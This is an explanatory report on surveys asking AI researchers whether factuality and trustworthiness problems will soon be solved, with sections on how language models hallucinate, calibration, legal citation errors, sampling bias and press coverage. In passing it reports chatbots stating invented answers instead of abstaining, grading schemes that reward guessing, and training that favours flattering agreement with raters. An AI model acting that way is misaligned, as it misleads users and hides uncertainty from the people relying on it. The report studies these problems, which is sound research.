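# Do AI Researchers Expect Factuality and Trustworthiness Problems to Be Solved Soon? What Surveys Have Found

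## What the surveys ask about: factuality, trustworthiness and "solved"

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that drew on a survey of 475 people. Around 60% of respondents disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness "would soon be solved" (AAAI, 2025). Factuality means that an AI system avoids false statements, and trustworthiness is a broader quality that includes factuality. Researchers still treat both as open problems. In July 2026 Henry Kautz, who had chaired the report's chapter on the subject, joined a panel discussion about it. *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) lists among the discussion's topics why preventing false outputs "remains AI's toughest problem".

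The answer matters most to people who have to decide now where to rely on AI. If a hospital expects false statements to disappear within two years, it can buy a transcription system and double-check the transcripts until then. Otherwise, it has to pay people to check them indefinitely or not use the system in consultations. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes how OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper inserted invented content into transcripts of medical conversations, and how Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, which led to a legal case.

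Court decisions provide an unusually public record of such failures. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal scholar Damien Charlotin lists cases in which a party relied on AI-invented material, usually citations to nonexistent rulings. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case of June 2023 in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. The list had passed 1,300 cases by April 2026, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court*, and had 2,184 on October 10, according to the AI vendor Vaquill. These counts cannot be used as an error rate, because more lawyers now use AI and the list includes only errors that somebody caught.

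### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

Most of the systems in question are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train such a program on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. To write an answer, the program computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities computed at each step, and no step checks whether the sentence is true.

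This procedure is very good at learning patterns. Spelling, grammar and polite phrasing recur constantly in the training text, so models rarely get them wrong, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. Suppose a model has to continue the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", and the training text never gave the OpenAI researcher's birthday. The model has still learned that a date comes next and what dates look like, so it can produce a well-formed date that is wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to image recognition. A program can learn to sort photographs of pets into cats and dogs, but no program, however advanced, could learn to label them with the pets' birthdays.

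*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that next-word training creates pressure toward such errors even when the training text contains no mistakes, and the mistakes in real training text add to the problem. Some errors have a different cause, and a better model can fix them. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive such a word in chunks like D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got 1.

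After next-word training, developers train the model further, partly to reduce false statements. That helps, but some remain, and Kalai and colleagues blame how the field grades its models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, so developers who choose between models by test score end up favoring the ones that guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that the later training is itself a source of false statements, because it rewards answers that human raters like, and raters tend to like answers that agree with them.

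False sentences come from the same process as true ones and read just as smoothly, so readers can't tell them apart by style. Shao suspects that fluency and an authoritative tone lead people to believe false statements, but calls this speculative until someone tests it.

### Factuality, hallucination, calibration and abstention

AAAI defines a system as factual if it refrains from outputting false statements. A system that says Sydney, rather than Canberra, is the capital of Australia fails this test, whether the mistake came from a bad source or from a guess.

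A hallucination is a false or invented statement that an AI system presents as fact. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered with an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none asked for context or said it didn't know.

Researchers do not all use the word "hallucination" this way. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes a model given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarization might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, even though it is true. An output can also match its source and be false. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's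 AI Overview, which summarizes search results, repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Of these two examples, only the claim about bees is a failure of factuality.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a calibrated chatbot marks a hundred answers "70% sure", about seventy of them are correct. The other thirty are still wrong, so calibration does not make a system factual, but it helps users judge how carefully to check an answer. It can also be easier to achieve than accuracy. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in that language, while a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

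Abstention is a model's declining to answer a question instead of guessing. Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how much difference it makes. Both took SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and OpenAI published these results:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answer | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

In the table, o4-mini gave slightly more right answers but also made nearly three times as many false statements. Anyone who claims that factuality is getting better or worse therefore has to say which measure they mean.

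### Trustworthiness

AAAI defines trustworthiness as factuality together with understandability, robustness and respect for human values. A system is understandable if people can follow how it reaches its output. One traditional way to achieve this is to replace a neural network with a simple formula whose terms a person can read. The chapter describes robustness research as the study of how small changes in training data affect a model's outputs. Engineers often use "robustness" to cover small changes in a user's question as well. Other parts of the report cover respect for human values.

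Trustworthiness includes factuality, so solving trustworthiness requires solving factuality. A respondent who doubts that factuality will be solved soon should be at least as doubtful about trustworthiness.

Trustworthiness is also harder to measure than factuality. For simple questions, researchers can test factuality against an answer key. They can't test explanations this way, because an explanation can be clear and still misdescribe what the system did. Robustness tests cover only the changes someone thought to try, and people disagree about which values a system should respect. In the AAAI survey, 59% agreed that trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined. Some respondents added that it makes no sense to call a system trustworthy or untrustworthy without considering the context in which it is used. Respondents' pessimism about trustworthiness is therefore hard to interpret.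 Some of those who disagreed that it would soon be solved may have doubted the technology, and others may have thought that nobody had defined a solution.

### What would count as solved

The word "solved" is also ambiguous. It could mean that AI systems make no errors, that they make fewer errors than a competent human, or that their errors are rare enough, or flagged well enough, for a given use.

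The strictest reading of "solved" is zero errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can meet this standard across all inputs. In a 2025 paper, however, Kalai and colleagues argue that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would want that program as an assistant. Zero errors is so demanding because people also want a system that answers a wide range of questions.

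AI systems have already met the human standard on some tests. Vals AI's *VLAIR* study (July 2025) compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 questions in US legal research. The lawyers could use any tool except generative AI. Evaluators who did not know where each answer came from scored the products at 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers at 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81% on the questions they answered, which was better than the lawyers but still left many errors. The comparison probably favors the products a little, because Vals AI suspects that the lawyers lost points for brevity, and vendors could withdraw before publication. The lawyers also did better on four of the ten types of question.

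Whether errors are rare enough for a given use depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Their proposal for grading models represents this harm as a penalty for wrong answers. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −9. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is above 0.9. If a wrong answer loses just 1 point, the expected score is positive whenever p is above 0.5. The same model should therefore abstain more often when errors do more harm.

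Legal citation shows how a tool can meet one of these standards and fail another. A research tool that gets 99 citations in 100 right would beat a competent lawyer who gets 98, but it would fail the test of zero errors. If its errors are independent, a brief with 30 of its citations has about a 26% chance of containing at least one bad one (1 − 0.99³⁰). Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found AI-invented authorities in a single brief and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two attorneys. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule requiring verification that the authorities cited in filings exist. Whether the hypothetical tool is good enough for court depends on whether the user can check its citations. A lawyer who looks up every citation before filing can use it safely,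 and a tool that reliably marked its own doubtful citations would need less checking. Someone who goes to court without a lawyer and has no way to check cannot use it safely. Existing products have done much worse than this hypothetical tool. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found legal research systems hallucinating at rates of 17% to 33%, even though these systems retrieve documents before they answer.

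A researcher could believe that AI will soon be good enough for lawyers who check its work, but that it will never be free of errors. That researcher might answer either yes or no when asked whether factuality will soon be solved. Some respondents to the AAAI survey objected to the word "solved" and wanted work to focus on risk and mitigation instead.

### The form of the answer

Experts can forecast by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, by giving the probability of an event by some date, or by giving the date at which an event reaches some probability. The AAAI result on factuality and trustworthiness comes from the first method, so it doesn't include probabilities. A researcher who sees a 45% chance of a solution within five years and another who sees a 2% chance can both disagree that one is coming soon. The 60% figure is the share of respondents who disagreed, not the probability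 of failure. Because "soon" has no date, later events can't show who was right.

A fixed-years question gives a date and asks for a probability, such as the probability that by the end of 2030 chatbots will make fewer false statements than professional fact-checkers. A fixed-probabilities question gives a probability, such as 50%, and asks for the year in which the chance that this has happened will reach it. Both are about the same curve, the probability that the event has happened by the end of each year. To be consistent, an expert who gives a 30% probability for the end of 2030 must name a later year for 50%. An expert who sees a 60% chance that the event never happens can't name a year for 50%, because the probability never rises above 40%, so a well-made survey lets people answer "never".

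When experts give both a date and a probability for a clearly defined event, anyone can also check a batch of their forecasts once the dates have passed. Experts, like chatbots, are well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the things they gave a 30% chance came true.

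## The 2025 AAAI survey: most respondents doubted a solution soon

The AAAI survey was part of a larger study of where AI research is heading. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, invited 24 experienced AI researchers to join her on a panel. They worked mostly online from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and met in person for one day in January 2025. The panel wrote a chapter on each of 17 topics. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, was the sole chair of the chapter on factuality and trustworthiness. AAAI also credits 15 researchers from outside the panel, all for work on other chapters.

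In Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), AAAI's executive director, Meredith Ellison, recalls working out possible topics and panel members with Rossi. Because they did not choose the panel at random, it could be knowledgeable and still unrepresentative. Ellison wanted the report to include as much of the AI community as possible, beyond "the smaller cadre of experts", and the survey served that purpose.

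### Who answered

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% gave corporate research. Just over half (53%) were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. About 20% were students. The vast majority listed AI as one of their main fields, but the respondents also included some neuroscientists, physicians, philosophers and economists.

The academic tilt could matter for a question about the near future because companies train the most capable language models, and their employees may know of methods or failures that outsiders don't. Only about 90 respondents came from corporate research, and Kautz's chapter does not break down the answers by employer, so readers can't tell whether the people who work most closely with the largest models were more or less hopeful than the professors.

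It is also unclear how many people received the survey. AAAI wanted the opinion of its "entire" community, which could include people who attend its conferences but aren't members. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from a task force that held roundtables with AAAI fellows at about the same time, describes the survey as gathering data from AAAI members. Neither document gives the number of invitations needed to calculate a response rate. Association Adviser puts attendance at AAAI's 2026 conference at 10,000, and the survey's 475 respondents equal less than 5% of that number. Conference attendees and survey recipients are different groups, but the respondents were probably a small part of the community AAAI hoped to hear from. The organizers of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), by contrast, contact authors from a fixed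 list of conferences and journals.

The AAAI report's table of contents lists no appendix for the questionnaire or the raw data. Each of the 17 chapters has a page that summarizes the survey answers on its topic. The page on factuality and trustworthiness paraphrases the questions, so the exact wording of the statement that 60% of respondents rejected is unknown.

### What they answered

Around 60% of respondents disagreed that either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. This figure may come from one question about both problems, or from two questions with similar results. With separate figures, we could check whether respondents were at least as doubtful about trustworthiness as about factuality, as they should be if their answers were consistent.

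The more the 59% who called trustworthiness ill-defined overlap with the 60% who doubted a solution soon, the harder the result is to interpret. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them gave both answers, because 59% and 60% add up to 119%, and at most 59% did. So between about a third of the doubters and nearly all of them also thought trustworthiness was ill-defined.

Over 75% of respondents considered the subject relevant or very relevant to their own research. Kautz's chapter applies this figure to "the AAAI community", but the figure covers only those who answered.

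The survey also asked which lines of research were important. It listed six approaches to factuality: external fact-checking tools, reinforcement, better data quality, data curation, synthetic training, and new neural network architectures. All six had support, although AAAI gives percentages only for the top two. The table shows the share of respondents who rated each line of research important, including those who chose "very important".

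| Line of research | For factuality | For trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| New neural network architectures | 73% | 77% |
| External fact-checking tools | 70% | not given |
| Models that describe their own reasoning | not given | 70% |
| Understandable models in place of neural networks | not given | 61% |
| Human-like personalities | not given | 24% |

A neural network's architecture is the plan of which parts it has and how information passes between them. Kautz's chapter does not specify which new architectures respondents had in mind, but its account of how language models remember things suggests one motive. A language model rebuilds a fact each time from pieces of information spread across the network, rather than looking it up as a database does, and the rebuilt version can be wrong. A network with a separate store of facts, which developers could inspect and correct, would work more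 like a database.

Jensen and colleagues describe another candidate, neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that reason by explicit logical rules. Researchers already use logic and subject-specific knowledge to filter hallucinations from a language model's output, but they have not found a general way to combine neural networks with logic programs. Translating between the two is difficult because a network's learning is spread over a huge number of numerical weights, while a logic program requires distinct symbols.

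External fact-checking tools give a model something more dependable to consult than its own memory. It can send arithmetic to a calculator, or look in a citation index to see whether a paper exists. A related method checks a finished answer against written rules. If a bank wrote a rule that nobody under 18 may open a certain account, the system would discard an answer that invited a 16-year-old to apply. Amazon Web Services already offered such checks when the report came out. Many systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search for relevant documents before answering and then summarize what they find. This helps, but the answer inherits the mistakes in the documents, and a search of the whole web can turn up satire.

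The other four approaches to factuality change how developers train a model. In reinforcement, people rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This can take thousands of raters, and their cost limits how much developers can use the method. Improving data quality and curating data both mean giving the model better text to learn from. Synthetic training uses text that a program has generated, ideally in a way that guarantees the text is correct.

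For trustworthiness, 70% wanted research on models that describe their own reasoning. Developers can prompt a language model to write out the steps behind an answer, or to warn the user when it is uncertain. The older idea of understandable models had 61% support. For example, a hospital could predict a pneumonia patient's risk by adding up separate contributions from age, blood pressure and other measurements, so a doctor could see exactly what had raised the score. Such a formula can't hold a conversation, so it can replace a neural network in only some jobs. As a compromise, a language model can condense complicated information into a decision tree, a chart of simple questions that a person can follow.

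Respondents' first choice, research on new architectures, may help explain their doubts about "soon". It is not among the four existing approaches listed in the chapter's main takeaways: fine-tuning (further training on selected data or human feedback), retrieval-augmented generation, checking outputs, and replacing complex models with simple ones. Someone who expects the solution to come from a kind of network that nobody has built yet has good reason to expect a wait. The link is only suggestive, since a person can call research on new architectures important without believing that current ones will fail, and fact-checking tools, which already existed, were only three points behind.

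Answers in other parts of the survey fit this reading, suggesting that many respondents expected progress to require something new. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up existing systems was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

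In written comments, some respondents suggested working on risk and mitigation rather than on "solving" the two problems. They also asked for systems that present several sides of an issue, openness about where training data comes from, and AI agents that can update their knowledge without becoming less reliable.

### Are "most scientists" pessimistic?

The opening summary of Kautz's chapter says that "most scientists are pessimistic" about a solution in the near future. The survey supports that claim about most respondents but not about most scientists, because the respondents chose to answer a questionnaire from one scientific society and about a fifth of them were students.

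Calling the respondents "pessimistic" also overstates their answers. The survey gave no date for "soon", so a researcher who expected a solution in eight years could disagree that one was coming soon and still be optimistic about the field.

The other 40% are just as hard to interpret, because the chapter does not separate people who agreed from people who took no position. In the chapter on AI evaluation, 17% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that a lack of rigor in evaluation was holding back research, and 25% took the middle option on whether organizations would hesitate to deploy AI without better evaluation. If the factuality question also offered a middle option and drew similar shares, only 15% to 23% of respondents agreed that a solution was coming soon, and the doubters outnumbered them by roughly three or four to one. If it offered no middle option, as many as 40% may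 have agreed, and the ratio falls to three to two.

The chapter also does not separate mild from strong disagreement. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the same report chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, does separate them. Of those who answered its questions, 47% disagreed and 32% strongly disagreed that the current perception of AI's abilities matches reality. This chapter also prints its results question by question, so readers can see much more clearly what respondents were rejecting.

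The report contains a few errors that suggest light editing. Brooks's chapter gives a total of 59% for a proposal that 40% supported and 29% strongly supported, but those figures add up to 69%. Kautz's takeaways say that trustworthiness "extends trustworthiness", though the chapter's later text makes clear he meant that it extends factuality. These errors are a reason not to rely on differences of a few percentage points, but they don't cast serious doubt on the main result.

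### Sampling error and self-selection

Even a random sample would have some sampling error. If n people answer and a share p of them disagree, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If all 475 people answered and 60% disagreed, the margin would be about 4 points, so the true share would probably lie between 56% and 64%.

Probably not all 475 respondents answered the questions on factuality and trustworthiness, however, because people could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on perception and reality, and 31% those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). Kautz's chapter does not give the number for factuality and trustworthiness.

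Two more chapters omit the number of respondents, but it can be inferred from their percentages. The chapter on AI agents reports that 68.86% of respondents chose one answer, 54.49% another and 41.32% a third, which exactly matches 115, 91 and 69 people out of 167. In the chapter on ethics and safety, figures such as 58.75% and 49.38% suggest 160 respondents. About a third of the survey's respondents therefore answered each block, much like the blocks on embodied AI and on perception. The factuality figures are whole numbers, so this method doesn't work for them.

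The margin for the 60% result depends on which of these blocks it most resembled:

| If as many people answered as ... | Answers | Margin of error | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| took the whole survey | 475 | about 4 points | 56% to 64% |
| answered on reasoning | about 261 | about 6 points | 54% to 66% |
| answered on ethics and safety | 160 | about 8 points | 52% to 68% |
| answered on embodied AI | about 147 | about 8 points | 52% to 68% |

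A majority still disagrees in every row, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the result, even if only a third of the respondents answered.

These margins assume a random sample, but respondents chose whether to take the survey and probably also which blocks to answer. The chapters on embodied AI and on perception both include a warning about this bias. Kautz's chapter does not, but over 75% of its respondents considered the topic relevant to their own work, which suggests that the people who chose to answer that block mostly had a stake in it.

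A modest difference in willingness to answer could shift the result by more than any margin of error in the table. Suppose that exactly half of AAAI's community doubted a solution soon, and that doubters were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to respond. There would be 150 doubters for every 100 other respondents, so the survey would report 60%. If doubters were instead less likely to respond by the same factor, a result of 60% would mean that about 69% of the community had doubts. A larger survey with the same imbalance would have a smaller margin of error but the same bias.

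The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Researchers who work on false statements see many of them, which could make them more pessimistic than their colleagues. But they may have chosen the problem because they think it can be solved. The survey is decent evidence that doubt was common among engaged, mostly academic AI researchers in 2024 or early 2025, but weak evidence about whether the share of doubters across the whole field was closer to 50% or 70%.

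### How the press retold it

Much of the public learned of the result from news articles, which reworded it in different ways. *Gen AI's Accuracy Problems Aren't Going Away Anytime Soon, Researchers Say* (2025), a news story copied on the blog Times of Ahmedabad, stays close to the survey. It reports that about 60% of respondents "indicated doubts" that factuality or trustworthiness concerns would be solved soon.

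Search Engine Journal's *AI Researchers Warn* refers to "60% of AI researchers expressing pessimism" about factuality but leaves out trustworthiness. It then advises marketers to prepare for continuous human oversight of AI-written content. The advice may well be sensible, particularly since the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of December 2024 answered fewer than half of the SimpleQA questions correctly. But the respondents who doubted that a solution would come soon gave no view on how long people would need to keep checking.

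Other accounts softened the finding or left it out. *How Can AI Be Used Safely?* (Shein, 2025) changed the chapter's "most scientists" to "some AI experts", which would be true even if only 5% had doubts, and gave no percentage. *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) called all 475 respondents AI researchers without mentioning the students. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* led with the AGI result, as The Decoder did, and quoted the chapter's statement that factuality is "far from solved" without the 60% figure. It reported the AGI result as 76% of 475 respondents, but fewer people may have answered that question because respondents could skip blocks.

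However, Kautz told Gizmodo in an email that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perception lags "about a year or two behind the technology". This complicates his own chapter's summary. If he is right, some respondents were judging chatbots from 2023 when they answered. Their forecast could still come true, but they would have based it on an outdated picture of what the systems could do. Kautz expected the next improvement to come from teams of AI agents that continually fact-check one another. Jensen and colleagues also saw promise in this approach, because agents with different specialties can catch each other's mistakes.

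The two academics in the Times of Ahmedabad article gave reasons for and against expecting a solution soon. John Thickstun of Cornell University had worked in the field for over a decade and was shocked by how fast it had progressed. But he had seen no evidence in the previous couple of years that highly factual language models would arrive soon, and he thought the hope that larger models would fix the problem had always been too optimistic. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, a member of Rossi's panel, said that researchers tend to be cautious and "not believe something until it actually works". He added that they had failed to foresee how quickly AI would change, and might do so again if the change sped up.

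Thickstun's argument is more specific because it concerns factuality itself. Models can improve at other abilities without making fewer false statements. Conitzer warns about the forecasters, since a community that waits for proof before believing in an advance will tend to predict it late.

### The later panel discussion

On July 14, 2026, Smith posted a video discussion of Kautz's chapter to AIhub, a website about AI research. It was the sixth in a series about the report. Rossi moderated, and the speakers were Kautz, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington and TrueMedia.org, and Kush Varshney of IBM. Etzioni, unlike Varshney, had served on the original panel. The post lists the topics discussed but doesn't summarize each speaker's arguments.

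The conversation may be older than the post. Underline's *The Future of AI Research* (2025), a page of recorded webinars, lists one on AI factuality and trustworthiness, with Rossi and Etzioni among the speakers, under November 17, 2025. The other webinars have the same date, so it may only be the upload date for the series. Either way, the post's description of false outputs as AI's toughest problem may reflect the situation in late 2025 rather than the following summer. The program listed the same four remedies as Kautz's chapter had in March 2025, and again omitted the new architectures that respondents most wanted.

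## Probability forecasts from thousands of AI authors

Unlike the AAAI survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asked researchers for probabilities and the years they apply to. It had nearly six times as many respondents as the AAAI survey. It did not ask whether factuality would be solved. Its closest questions were whether AI systems will give the true reasons for their choices, which is part of trustworthiness, and when they will answer factual questions better than an expert.

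AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the survey under Katja Grace. The latest published answers date from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, October 2025) analyzes them alongside the 2022 answers.

### Who answered, and who did not

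For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues listed about 21,800 researchers who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Because AAAI runs one of these conferences, some people may have taken both surveys. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of the researchers, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people reached, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. That is below the median of 26% in an analysis of 199 surveys, but the same analysis suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

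According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team tested whether payment would raise the response rate by first offering $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Payment matters because it attracts people who have no particular interest in the subject. The invitation also gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so a researcher with strong feelings about AI explanations had little reason to expect a question about them.

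Respondents to the AAAI survey chose their topics, whereas software assigned most ESPAI questions at random. For example, each person received four of 39 tasks to forecast, which produced about 250 estimates per task. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, so respondents had very little opportunity to bias the results by picking the subjects they cared about.

The main remaining worry is that the 15% who responded differ from the 85% who didn't. Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 randomly chosen respondents and 589 randomly chosen non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022)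 found a similar imbalance in a 2019 survey, where the NeurIPS and ICML authors who responded had weaker publication records than those who didn't and more often worked at universities.

ESPAI therefore tilts toward academics, as the AAAI survey does, but a rough calculation suggests that this matters little. If a fifth of the respondents worked in industry, industry researchers would make up about 31% of everyone invited. If the share of doubters on some question were 20 percentage points lower among industry researchers than among academics, correcting the imbalance would lower the overall share by only about two points.

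Respondents also answered quickly. Grace and colleagues estimated that the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which had nearly the same questions, asked respondents for their "current best guesses". The forecasts are informed people's first impressions, and few respondents can have stopped to research them.

### Will users in 2028 know a system's true reasons?

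The question closest to trustworthiness, new in 2023, was whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 will be able to find out the "true reasons" behind a system's choice. A system meets this standard if it "correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand", even if the choice itself is incorrect.

The question is about understandability, one part of AAAI's definition of trustworthiness, because it concerns whether a system gives the real reason for its decision, not whether the decision was right. For example, a bank's AI system that refuses a loan because of the applicant's income, and tells him so, passes even if refusing him was a mistake. If the refusal actually depended on his neighborhood, the system fails by giving that explanation, even if he would never have repaid the loan. The question overlaps with factuality only because a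 wrong explanation is a false statement about the system's own workings.

There were 912 answers:

| Answer | Probability | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | above 90% | 5% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. AI Impacts' web page gives 5% for "very unlikely", but that must be an error, since the five shares would then add up to only 80%.

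Sixty-one percent of respondents put the chance below 40%, and 20% put it above 60%. The 61% is close to AAAI's 60% only by coincidence, because the surveys asked different questions. AAAI's figure is the share who disagreed that factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved, with "soon" undefined, while ESPAI's is the share who gave a low probability to one part of trustworthiness being achieved by a particular year. Most respondents to both surveys were doubtful, and ESPAI also gives some indication of how doubtful its respondents were.

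The table implies an average probability of about 36% if everyone meant the middle of the range they chose, 25% if everyone meant the bottom, and 47% if everyone meant the top. Respondents as a group thus considered truthful explanations by 2028 less likely than not, but far from impossible.

With 912 answers, the usual margin of error for the 61% is about 3 points. Self-selection could cause a larger error. But as in the AAAI survey, if the field were evenly divided, doubters would need to have responded at more than one and a half times the rate of the others to produce this majority, and ESPAI's invitation didn't mention the subject.

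One group might have done so. AI Impacts has ties to the community of researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and Grace accepts in its *FAQ* (October 2025) that members of that community are probably more likely to take part. They may also worry more than others about AI systems that hide their reasons. However, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had put the chance below 40% and we removed them, about 57% of the remaining respondents would still have put it below 40%.

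After 2028, people can compare this forecast with the outcome, though they may still disagree about whether it was right. A user may not be able to tell from an explanation whether it matches what happened inside the system, so someone will have to find a way to check.

### Can at least some systems be trusted by 2043?

ESPAI also asked how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Between 649 and 667 people rated each trait. For the trait "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions", the median answer was "even chance", or 40–60%. Grace and colleagues chart the full distribution without printing percentages, but the median means that no more than half of respondents can have chosen "likely" or "very likely".

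The 2043 target is much easier than the one for 2028. Developers have fifteen more years to reach it, and it requires only some systems to explain themselves truthfully, whereas the 2028 question was about typical systems. Given these differences, the rise in the median answer from "unlikely" to "even chance" is small. Many respondents seem to have doubted that time alone would fix the problem.

Respondents were far more confident that some AI systems in 2043 would be able to talk like a human expert. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 81% considered this likely or very likely for most topics. Slightly more (82%) expected systems to find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69% expected them to surprise people frequently. Many respondents therefore expected AI to talk like an expert but were not confident that it would explain itself accurately.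 This could mislead users, because people often judge an explanation by how well it reads.

In ESPAI, 1,345 respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI making it easy to spread false information. The question's example was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. This scenario is about people using AI to deceive others, which even a perfectly factual chatbot would do little to stop. The result is therefore not a forecast of whether chatbots will keep making mistakes of their own.

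### Three tasks that involve answering questions

ESPAI's 39 tasks include three about factual questions. For each, respondents forecast when it would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could, within a year, build a system to do it if the lab chose to. A task can therefore be feasible before anyone has done it, and long before the public can use the result.

The first task was for an AI system to find answers on the internet to "any 'easily Googleable' factoid questions posed in natural language" and to answer them "better than an expert on the relevant topic (with internet access)". The examples were the name of the poison in oleander plants and the number of lizard species in Great Britain.

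The second had the same conditions but replaced factoids with "factual but open ended" questions, such as when home insurance pays for a new roof, or what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on a microwave. Such questions have correct answers, but a useful reply takes a few sentences and depends on the circumstances.

The third task was to "give good answers in natural language" to factual questions "for which there are no definite correct answers". Respondents saw the examples "Is the thylacine extinct?", "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?" and a question about what causes the demographic transition, the shift from large families and early deaths to small families and long lives. The description doesn't mention an expert or the internet.

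### Why beating an expert is a different test from being factual

An AI system can pass the first two tasks and still make false statements, because experts make them too. If a system beat the expert by answering 98% of questions correctly, it would still give 200,000 wrong answers a day when handling ten million such questions daily. Passing doesn't require it to sound less certain when it is wrong.

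The tasks also leave out the questions that cause the most trouble. An easily searchable question by definition has an answer on the web, so a system could be very good at looking up facts about oleander and still make up an obscure person's birthday.

It is also unclear what "better" means. If speed counts, a chatbot that takes two seconds would beat an expert who needs ten minutes to find out how many lizard species Britain has. If only accuracy counts, an expert with a browser is very hard to beat on questions this simple, since both will usually be right. The word "any" is ambiguous too. A respondent who thought the system had to do better on average would name an early date, while one who thought it had to do better on every question would name a much later one, because a single invented answer could be enough to fail. That strict reading comes close to requiring no errors at all, though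 only on questions that are easy to look up.

In another respect, the tasks require more than factuality. A system that always abstained would make no false statements but would fail all three. Someone with flickering lights wants to know whether to worry, and an answer with no false sentences can still leave out the dangerous possibility. Factuality is therefore not enough to pass these tests and, at least on the looser reading, not necessary either.

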